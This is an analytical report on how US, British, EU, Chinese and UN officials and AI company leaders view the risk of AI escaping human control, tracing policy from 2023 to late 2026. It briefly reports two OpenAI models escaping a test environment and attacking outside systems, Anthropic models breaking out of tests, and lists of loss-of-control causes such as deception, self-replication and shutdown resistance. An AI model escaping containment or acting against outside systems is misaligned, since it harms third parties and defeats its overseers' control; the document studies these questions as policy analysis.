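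But the order only required companies to report their results. It set no standard that a model had to meet, so a company could still release a model with alarming results. In October 2024 Biden added a memorandum on military and intelligence uses, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which combined wider use of AI with efforts to make it safe and trustworthy. Biden's officials were evidently planning for the possibility that AI could evade human control, but asking companies for test results did not require them to think this likely.

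Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, was clearer about the arrival premise after he left office. In a 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, excerpted in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, he said the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" after its term ended. Klein said the technology was two to three years away and asked why, then, the government had done so little to hold it back. Buchanan answered that expecting the technology soon was consistent with having no "14-point plan" for the years when it might arrive. He defended export controls on chips as a way to gain time, and the new AI Safety Institute as something the next administration could use.

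An official can believe a forecast without knowing what to do about it, so this calm doesn't prove that the government misunderstood its own forecast, which is how one commenter on the excerpt read it. But chip controls also appeal to people who worry only about China, so they don't show whether Buchanan held any existential-risk premise beyond the arrival of advanced AI.

### The reversal of 2025

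Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he also promised that AI "will never replace human beings". He was talking about jobs, but AGI could do many of them, so his promise is hard to reconcile with the arrival premise.

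Other officials treated safety as an excuse for regulation. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the most detailed case against the premises in an August 9 post on X (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025), well before he blamed a "doomer industrial complex" for public distrust of AI. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the post with approval in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks wrote that people who predicted a "rapid take-off" had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he argued, the leading models had similar scores, their makers kept overtaking one another, and each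 model was developing its own specialties. He called AGI itself overhyped. He most feared an alliance of companies and government that used AI for censorship and control.

His observations were reasonable, but they came too early to settle the question. *AI 2027* places its intelligence explosion in 2027, and in Davidson and Houlden's growth model, a feedback loop that is about to take off can look the same in its first year as one that will fade. Sacks also wrote that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", but the usual argument for the control premise requires only that an AI learn the wrong goals in training, not that it choose its own. He acknowledged that the situation "could change".

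Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, thought about the race with China in commercial terms. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he described the goal as having most of the world use American chips, models and applications. This would be an odd measure of success for someone who expected superintelligence within a few years, because market share might not matter to the first country to control it.

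Sacks held to his view into 2026. At Davos in January, he called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" and feared that 1,200 different state laws could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*).

### Mythos and the directives of June 2026

The policy began to change in April, when Anthropic revealed that Mythos could find flaws in software. This ability can help hospitals and banks repair their systems, but it can also help criminals shut them down. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, while the National Security Agency (NSA) used the model to look for flaws in Microsoft products. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models for testing by the center that Lutnick had renamed.

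Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* concludes that officials had realized safety concerns "were no mere hand-wringing", echoing a phrase Vance had used in Paris. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, is right that they had reversed their position on testing. But he describes them worrying about hacking, which a person can do with a model that follows every instruction.

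Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2. It creates a category of "covered frontier model" and defines it by hacking ability alone. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Developers may then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval.

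Neither "safety" nor "human control" appears in the text. Of the three dangers in Biden's definition, only cyberattacks remain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to AI security, such as protecting it from attack. It also notes that some tasks in the two orders are similar. If the drafters had the older order in mind, they chose to leave out its phrase about evading human control.

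A memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI followed on June 5 (some accounts say June 6). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaces Biden's 2024 memorandum and requires that any AI these agencies adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues chosen objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. It also tells agencies to prioritize research on steering and controlling AI. People don't usually order research on a problem they consider solved, so this instruction is the best evidence in either directive that someone in the administration took the control premise seriously.

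Much of the memorandum, however, is about which people control the AI. In February, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Someone afraid of misaligned AI might want the developer to keep an emergency switch, since the developer could be the first to notice a problem.

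Outside readers drew opposite conclusions from the memorandum. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's commitments to civil liberties lip service. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from careful governance to fast adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, finds more restraint in both directives and counts rogue behavior by AI models among the causes. But the only person he quotes about the change in mood is the head of an advocacy group, who spoke in February, before Mythos.

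### Fear of losing control, or of hackers and China

On June 12 the Commerce Department went further than either directive, using its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), another company had apparently warned that foreign adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding software flaws. Anthropic took both models offline worldwide, and the administration restored access several weeks later. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

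These measures make it possible to test what officials were afraid of, because the two fears call for different rules.

| Question | If officials feared losing control | If they feared hackers and China | What they did in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should the government test? | Deception, self-replication and resistance to shutdown | Hacking ability | Hacking ability |
| When should it test? | Before the company uses the model internally | Before outsiders get the model | Up to 30 days before release to other partners |
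| Who should lose access to a dangerous model? | Everyone, including its developer | Foreigners and criminals | Foreign nationals |
| How fast should the military adopt AI? | Only as fast as people learn to control it | As fast as possible | "Without delay" |
| How important is research on steering AI? | Urgent | Useful | A priority, to meet "mission requirements" |

Four of the five answers fit the fear of hackers and China. The order about foreign nationals is especially revealing because it makes sense as a defense against spies, but a model that might escape its operators would be just as dangerous if only Americans used it. Only the research on steering fits the control premise better, and it is ambiguous because an army wants to control all its weapons.

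The administration had not spent much on either fear. It had cut the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency by a third, and its latest budget proposed cutting another $700 million. Yet the June 2 order gave the agency a large role. The order also set up a clearinghouse for software flaws under the Treasury, which had not specifically requested money for it for the coming fiscal year.

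Some officials may still hold the control premise privately. Many of the current and former national-security officials surveyed that spring and summer worried about losing control, and someone who did might settle for a cybersecurity order because it was the only kind Trump would sign. The directives are consistent with this possibility but are little evidence for it.

### Disagreements among the advisers

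Trump's advisers quarreled in public and in private, but the reporting doesn't show them disagreeing about whether AI could escape human control. Sacks left his post in March, but in May he reportedly helped persuade Trump to hold back an earlier version of the June 2 order. That version gave the government 90 days to review a model, and Sacks dropped his opposition when the period fell to 30 days. The dispute seems to have changed little else in the order, since Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the final text as nearly identical to a draft leaked on May 22.

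Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted more action and worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took his concerns seriously and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth openly disdained the company. Bessent clashed with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

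Lutnick changed course most visibly. A year after complaining about regulation in the name of national security, he signed the letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic. One senior official praised him for "fixing a problem".

Krishnan helped broker the early-access deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI before leaving at the end of June, according to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. He saw the AI race as a contest for customers, but evidently still wanted the government to inspect new models. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued Krishnan and Sacks's work, including their effort to override state AI laws. Some people in the administration therefore wanted faster action on Mythos while others wanted lighter rules, and neither position depended on a view about superintelligence.

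### The July breach and Trump's statements

The Hugging Face breach was a different kind of problem because no criminal or foreign government was behind it. Two OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment and, by Hugging Face's count, took 17,600 hacking actions against outside systems in the five days from July 9. Anthropic also disclosed that summer that its models had broken out of tests. The June 2 order was poorly suited to these events because its voluntary review comes shortly before release and its section on crime targets people who use AI to break into computers.

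In late July, a reporter from the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, asked Trump about new controls on AI. "We're looking at controls," he said (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). He seems to have meant rules for companies, because he then said that China had "virtually no controls" and that he didn't want restrictions to put America in second place. He called AI bigger than the internet and said that whoever wins with AI is "going to win", but he gave no date for AGI and did not say that people might lose control of it.

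Days later, the administration announced that it had finished the voluntary testing framework required by the June order. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*, describes it as a framework for cybersecurity risk and reports that the administration didn't disclose its contents. The framework may also cover models escaping from tests, but there is no public evidence that it does.

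On September 14, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

Three weeks later, after meeting leaders of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Apart from the name, the announcement gives little evidence that he expects superintelligence. The force's stated purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Trump compared the technology favorably with the Industrial Revolution, a comparison that someone who expects AI to remain a tool might also naturally make.

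Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the task force, and *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would help to lead it. Those choices suggest an interest in foreign rivals and consumers. The task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026). It could therefore hear about almost any kind of AI risk, including loss of control. But The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump didn't specify its powers or any oversight, so it's unclear from the announcement what the task force could do about those risks.

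In early November Trump sounded more open to regulation. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but he also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

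His tone changed from month to month more than his position did. In both July and November he was willing to consider some restrictions as long as America kept its lead over China, and in October he created a task force to protect that lead. Someone could hold this position and still think the extinction argument is a hoax. His condition also limits what even a worried adviser could persuade him to accept, because any rule strict enough to slow American companies would have to slow Chinese ones too.

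## Britain, the European Union, China and the United Nations

A rule that slowed both Chinese and American companies would require an international agreement, so Washington's options depend partly on what other governments believe. British legislators have left the clearest record of their views, because a small campaign group has spent two years asking them to sign a statement about superintelligence.

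### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began approaching British politicians it had never met in late 2024. It says it has since briefed more than 150 of them and the prime minister's office. According to lgonza, about three people did this work. By May 5, 2026, 125 legislators had signed the group's statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

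Of the politicians who met a campaigner and did not already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed afterward. That is a high rate for such an unfamiliar cause, but these politicians had all agreed to a meeting, and about half still didn't sign after hearing the argument in person. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce fewer than 80 signatures, so dozens of supporters seem to have signed without a briefing.

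ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three short paragraphs. The first notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They did so in 2023, and a signer can acknowledge that without agreeing with them. In the second, the signers state their own views, praising specialized AI for helping growth and public services and asserting that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the third, they call on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

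Lgonza describes the statement as "recognising AI extinction risk", but that is more than the signers agreed to. A legislator who thinks China would use a perfectly obedient superintelligence against Britain could agree with every word. The promise of binding regulation came from Labour's 2024 manifesto, so Labour signers were endorsing their party's policy. Still, the first sentence mentions "extinction", and a politician who found the idea ridiculous would probably not want to sign. Signing is therefore some evidence that a politician is open to the catastrophe premise, but not that they hold it.

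ControlAI's website named 120 supporters in the spring of 2026. The table compares them with all members of the legislatures they sat in at the time.

| Legislature | Named supporters | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 44 | 650 | 6.8% |
| House of Lords | 44 | About 800 | About 5.5% |
| Scottish Parliament | 16 | 129 | 12.4% |
| Welsh Senedd | 9 | 60 | 15% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 | 90 | 7.8% |
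| All five | 120 | About 1,730 | About 7% |

Lgonza gives a higher figure, about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which seems to come from dividing all 125 signatories by the membership of Westminster alone, although 32 sat elsewhere. The highest shares are in the Scottish and Welsh legislatures, which have little power over AI companies. Both held elections in May 2026, so some of these supporters may have lost their seats.

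The campaign has cross-party support, but it is uneven. The 44 members of Parliament (MPs) on its list include all four Greens elected in 2024 and all four MPs from Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, but only three Conservatives and only one of the 72 Liberal Democrats elected that year. Twenty-five are Labour, about 6% of the party's MPs. Serving ministers have to support government policy in public, so the list can't show what they think.

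ControlAI has had much less access to ministers than the AI industry has. Lgonza counts at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. These figures come from people who work with ControlAI, but are based on government disclosures.

### Two debates in the House of Lords

Two debates in January 2026 are more informative than the signatures, because the peers had to explain their views. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first on January 8 by quoting a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. Hansard (2026) records that McCallum had spoken of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". This is the control premise, and McCallum's job is to rank threats, but he called it a potential future risk, and the quoted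 warning includes no date or probability.

Fairfax, who thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, asked the government to recognize superintelligence as an extinction threat. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, but Amodei had not said that his 25% figure meant extinction.

Baroness Kidron, who sits with no party, also expected AI to escape human control. She thought this would happen because people had built systems that nobody was responsible for and nobody could inspect or stop in time, not because AI would become clever. Her example was a £240 million defense contract that the government had just awarded to Palantir. Someone can fear this kind of loss of control without expecting superintelligence. Baroness Bennett, a Green, was openly skeptical of the arrival premise. She said there was a lot of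 hype about AGI, and used most of her time to discuss a power cut in Berlin and what would happen to AI-based flood warnings if the power failed.

Lord Hunt's debate on an international moratorium followed on January 29. Of the ten peers who spoke besides the minister, five supported a moratorium or prohibition. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, thought one "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term because Donald Trump would stand in the way. The other four thought that a moratorium would not work, or that Britain should not suppress the technology. Four of the five supporters were on ControlAI's list that spring, and none of the other five speakers was. Peers who signed the statement therefore seem more likely to want a ban, even though the statement doesn't mention one.

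Most of the disagreement was about what to do, since almost everyone accepted that there was some danger. Lord Markham, a Conservative, said that knowledgeable people put the risk at "10% or so" and called that significant. He opposed a one-sided moratorium because North Korea or al-Qaeda might then develop superintelligence first. He thought superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons program. This version of the concealment premise is more plausible for a stolen model than for one built from scratch, which would require a data center that al-Qaeda would struggle to hide.

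Baroness Harding had given the best argument for acting early, and Hunt repeated it. In the 1980s, when scientists could keep human embryos alive for only two days, Mary Warnock's committee on fertility research proposed a limit of 14. The rule settled the question before the technology arrived, and it lasted for 40 years. The comparison supports deciding early, but it is less helpful on enforcement. Britain could enforce Warnock's rule in its own laboratories, and an embryo kept alive for 15 days in another country was no danger to anyone in Britain, but a superintelligence built abroad could be.

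The debates drew people who were already concerned. Excluding ministers, 20 peers spoke in one or both debates, and 11 of them were on ControlAI's list, compared with about one in 18 of the House as a whole.

British ministers were noncommittal about whether superintelligence would arrive. On January 26, the government's position was that people still disagreed about whether it was achievable, according to Westminster Brief. Eight days later, Lord Leong told the House that "some experts" believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). In the moratorium debate, Baroness Lloyd said the AI Security Institute was tracking abilities that could help AI evade human control, and that a fund the institute supported was distributing £15 million for alignment research (Hansard). So officials were already planning to some extent for AI that could escape human control, while ministers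 attributed the prediction that superhuman AI could arrive to other people.

### Sobel's bill and the letter to Burnham

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who later introduced ControlAI's bill, drafted an amendment on emergency shutdown powers with input from the group. Eleven MPs sponsored the amendment, which would have required ministers to report on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

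His September bill went much further. It would ban superintelligence, make breaking the ban a crime punishable by fines or prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons quotes its definition, which covers AI that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" the people in authority. A system qualifies if it could defeat the people meant to control it, whereas the definition in Bernie Sanders's bill depends on how AI compares with human abilities. Sobel told the Commons that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The bill therefore depends on the control premise, but a supporter needn't accept the catastrophe premise, since a government can lose its authority without humanity dying out.

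Sobel introduced the bill on September 8, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, asking him to support it and to pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signers included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signers make up only about 5% of Parliament, but their letter is better evidence of belief than the campaign statement, because they were asking for a ban on something that most of their colleagues still saw as science fiction or an industry to attract. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

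Journalists sometimes describe this support as a broader shift in opinion, as Ahmed (2026) does in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* when he writes that politicians in London "increasingly think so". He relied on the same campaign and its 125 or so supporters, not on a vote, so his article is not additional evidence. His interview with Baroness Berger, who leads the effort in Parliament, is more useful. She spoke of a "far more existential risk" from companies racing to build superintelligence. But her first complaint was that Britain was falling behind, and when she described success, she put investment in British AI ahead of recognizing the threat.

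### From Sunak to Burnham

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, was the first British prime minister to discuss the control premise at length. In a speech at the Royal Society in October 2023, he said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could completely lose control of AI, but added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". He set up what is now the AI Security Institute, and in November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of problems in keeping AI aligned with human intent, but doesn't estimate how likely either is.

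The Labour government that followed promised binding rules for the most powerful models but had not introduced them by the January debates. In February 2025 it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. The same month it declined to sign a Paris summit declaration that about 60 countries signed. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that ministers were preparing a "regulation for growth Bill" by July 2026.

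Burnham gave AI a higher priority and reorganized the government around it, as *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes. On October 12, Narayan said that Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and wanted machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge". In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he asserts the premise that superintelligence is arriving as his own view, whereas ministers in January had attributed it to experts. The assertion may have been rhetorical, though, since the social harms he went on to discuss were sexual deepfakes and children's use of social media.

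The next day a Commons committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic about why they had left, then put their evidence to representatives of four AI companies. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said the former employees had warned of catastrophic risks. He added that companies should not be free to "unleash dangers they cannot control" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

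On November 30 Burnham told senior MPs that the world was approaching a point where AI could improve itself with little or no human involvement. He read from a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. In passages quoted in Byrne’s *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute said companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It believed AI could advance faster than people’s ability to oversee and control it, but was "highly uncertain" about this. According to The Straits Times’ *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

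Burnham thus publicly accepted the control premise and much of the speed premise, since he expected AI to take over AI research but didn't say how soon superintelligence might follow. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls this shift "a dangerous tipping point", but gives no probability and doesn't mention extinction.

Burnham's view, like Ursula von der Leyen's forecast of human-level AI, came partly from the companies. He had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier, and he told the MPs that some people in the labs were becoming worried. He also had advice from more than a hundred technical staff at a government institute that has tested over 30 models, although the institute depends on the companies for access.

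He proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027:

1. People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
4. AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

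The second and third would help if the concealment premise is right. Byrne pressed Burnham on this point, noting that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluation. Burnham answered that he had been talking to the companies directly and that they wanted governments to intervene.

None of this would yet force a company to slow down. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The £500 million he cited covers AI-powered cyber defenses and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, as well as tests of frontier models. Much of what he said that day was about hackers, who had just attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with AI tools. He said organizations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Cyberattacks were the immediate problem, as in Washington, but Burnham's main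 warning was that AI could evade human control, a danger Trump's June order left out.

### The European Union

Von der Leyen has spoken about extinction and human-level AI, but the European Union's clearest text on losing control is the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a technical document that the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that makers of the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

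The code defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to goal changes, power-seeking, and AI that creates or improves other AI. That list contains most of Bostrom's and Omohundro's argument. The speed premise depends on the last item, although the code gives no timetable. The definition doesn't mention extinction, so it covers the control premise but not the catastrophe premise.

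Under the code, each company is expected to estimate the probability and severity of loss of control for its own model and to decide in advance what level of risk it would accept. The code itself contains no estimate of how likely loss of control is. Leaving the estimate to companies is sensible if the risk differs from model to model. It also lets the Commission require companies to take the control premise seriously without committing itself to a number.

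Independent experts drafted the code, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups, so the wording is partly evidence of what worried scientists think. The Commission and the member states then approved it as an adequate way to comply with the law. Their approval puts them at the planning level but doesn't show that von der Leyen or any head of government personally expects AI to escape control. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it and Meta refused, although the AI Act's underlying duties apply to Meta too.

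Von der Leyen's own priorities have been more commercial. At the Paris summit in February 2025 she announced a plan to raise €200 billion to invest in AI. Her speeches are compatible with the code, but they don't reflect how much of the argument about misaligned AI has already entered European regulation.

### China

China's leaders also call for "controllable" AI, but they use the word in two senses. At an April 25, 2025 study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, Xi Jinping said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks, according to the state news agency Xinhua. He called for monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and "controllable". He also called for AI chips and software that were "independent and controllable", meaning that foreign governments could not cut off the supply.

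A Chinese official might demand controllable AI because AI could disobey people or say things the Party forbids, or because the United States could stop selling chips. Xi's mention of early warning and emergency response suggests that he had accidents in mind as well as supply chains. But the published account of his remarks contains no forecast of AGI and no probability of disaster, so it is weak evidence that he holds the control premise.

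A technical document is again more explicit. China's cybersecurity standards committee published the first *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It described a future risk that AI would acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and connected it to human survival. This version includes both the control and the catastrophe premises, and goes further on catastrophe than the definition in the European code, but doesn't estimate the probability of either.

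The framework is non-binding guidance, and a standards committee may list a risk that the Politburo considers remote. In its economic plans, the government treats AI as a tool to spread as widely as possible. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI-powered devices and agents by 2030. That target makes more sense if the leadership expects AI to remain a normal technology than if it expects superintelligence within the decade. Outsiders can't easily tell which view the leadership holds, because Chinese officials seldom disagree with one another in public and no independent pollster can survey them.

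China has at least said that it wants international rules. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. American officials who oppose slowing down often assume that China would never slow down too. China's framework would give its negotiators an official text that calls losing control of AI a danger, though it doesn't prove those officials wrong.

### The United Nations and the Paris Call

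UN Secretary-General António Guterres first raised the catastrophe premise in July 2023, when he told the Security Council that AI's creators had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He was quoting others, much as ControlAI's signers do, and he gave no probability and didn't say whether he agreed. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which it adopted in March 2024 without a vote, was mainly about using safe AI for economic development.

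The experts on the UN scientific panel that examined the Hugging Face breach speak only for themselves, and the General Assembly did not ask them to recommend policies. Their findings therefore do not represent the position of the UN's member states, some of which would reject them.

On November 23, 2026, Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That is very fast for the UN, whose members took eleven months to settle the terms of a scientific panel they had already agreed to create, and that panel only assesses evidence. The short deadline would be consistent with accepting the speed premise, but a secretary-general might also set one simply to get governments moving. Guterres can't make governments comply, and his term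 ends on December 31, so his successor will have to take up the proposal.

Two weeks earlier, on November 9, a smaller group had signed French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to alert one another to serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Alerts and outside testing would help against both hackers and a model that escaped its developers, so signing doesn't show which of these a government fears.

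The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration three years earlier, but it only required them to agree that the danger existed.

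## What AI company leaders say about the risk

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call while Google and Meta did not, and the leaders of these companies also talk about the risk differently. Founders of companies created to build AGI tend to say that it could go catastrophically wrong, while leaders of older technology companies tend to play this down or say little about it. There are exceptions, and several founders have changed how they talk about the risk more than once.

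### Four founders

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and is now its chairman, shortened his forecast for AGI twice in 2026. He had long said it would arrive in five to ten years, as 程 (2026) recalls in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. In June he said three to five years. In October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three, according to the Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026). He defines AGI more strictly than most, as having all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. As a test, he has suggested giving an AI only the science known before 1901 and seeing whether it can work out what Einstein published in 1905.

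Hassabis signed the 2023 extinction statement. In 2025 he called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous", according to a Future of Life Institute review of leaders' statements. But he told the Journal that regulating a technology nobody fully understands would almost certainly produce the wrong rules, which would be worse than none. He has also called for "urgent action" before AGI arrives (TechRadar, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*) and proposed a public-private regulator. Perhaps he wants a flexible body instead of detailed laws. If his forecast is right, though, a government that waits until it understands the technology may not act before AGI arrives.

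Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, is more certain than the others that people will lose control, but also more optimistic about the outcome. In a July interview with The Economist, partially transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he guessed that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thought people were unlikely to still be in control in ten years, because AI would surpass humans by far more than humans surpass chimpanzees. Yet he called "an age of amazing abundance" the most likely outcome, and said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it".

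Elon Musk's estimate of the risk is hard to determine. In October 2024 he said there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). When The Economist asked whether he still saw a 10% to 20% chance of killer robots ending humanity, he answered that in the long run we are all dead and described the heat death of the universe. According to the summary published with the transcript, he maintained the figure, but he said only that the risk was "not zero". In September, TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) relayed the senator's account that Musk had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 20%. Later that month, Musk told China Media Group that a good outcome had about a 90% chance and a bad one 10%, according to *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026) in the Russian tabloid Life.ru.

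These figures don't show whether Musk has become more optimistic, because "goes bad" could include much more than the destruction of humanity. They also seem to leave out permanent human disempowerment, which Carlsmith counts as a catastrophe. A future in which people live in abundance and AI is permanently in charge would also be a catastrophe by that definition, and Musk thinks something like it is the most likely outcome.

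Sam Altman's public position has changed the most. In 2015 he said AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In early 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that May he asked the Senate to license AI developers. In 2025 he wrote that the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable", and he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. According to TechSpot, he also predicted superintelligence by 2030, so the change did not come from doubt about the technology.

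On July 29, 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, Altman told reporters that he had talked to the White House about "the need to pace" AI (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September he named two ways that progress "could go very badly": people could lose control of AI, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power. He called the loss of control "unacceptable" (Scribner, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, 2026). The quoted passages don't mention extinction or give a probability, so they are less stark than what Altman said in 2015 and 2023, but they state the control premise more directly.

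In September 2025, Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. He didn't define that outcome, but journalists have supplied their own definitions. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, writes that the future he meant was "our existence". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* gives his range as 10% to 25% and treats it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity.

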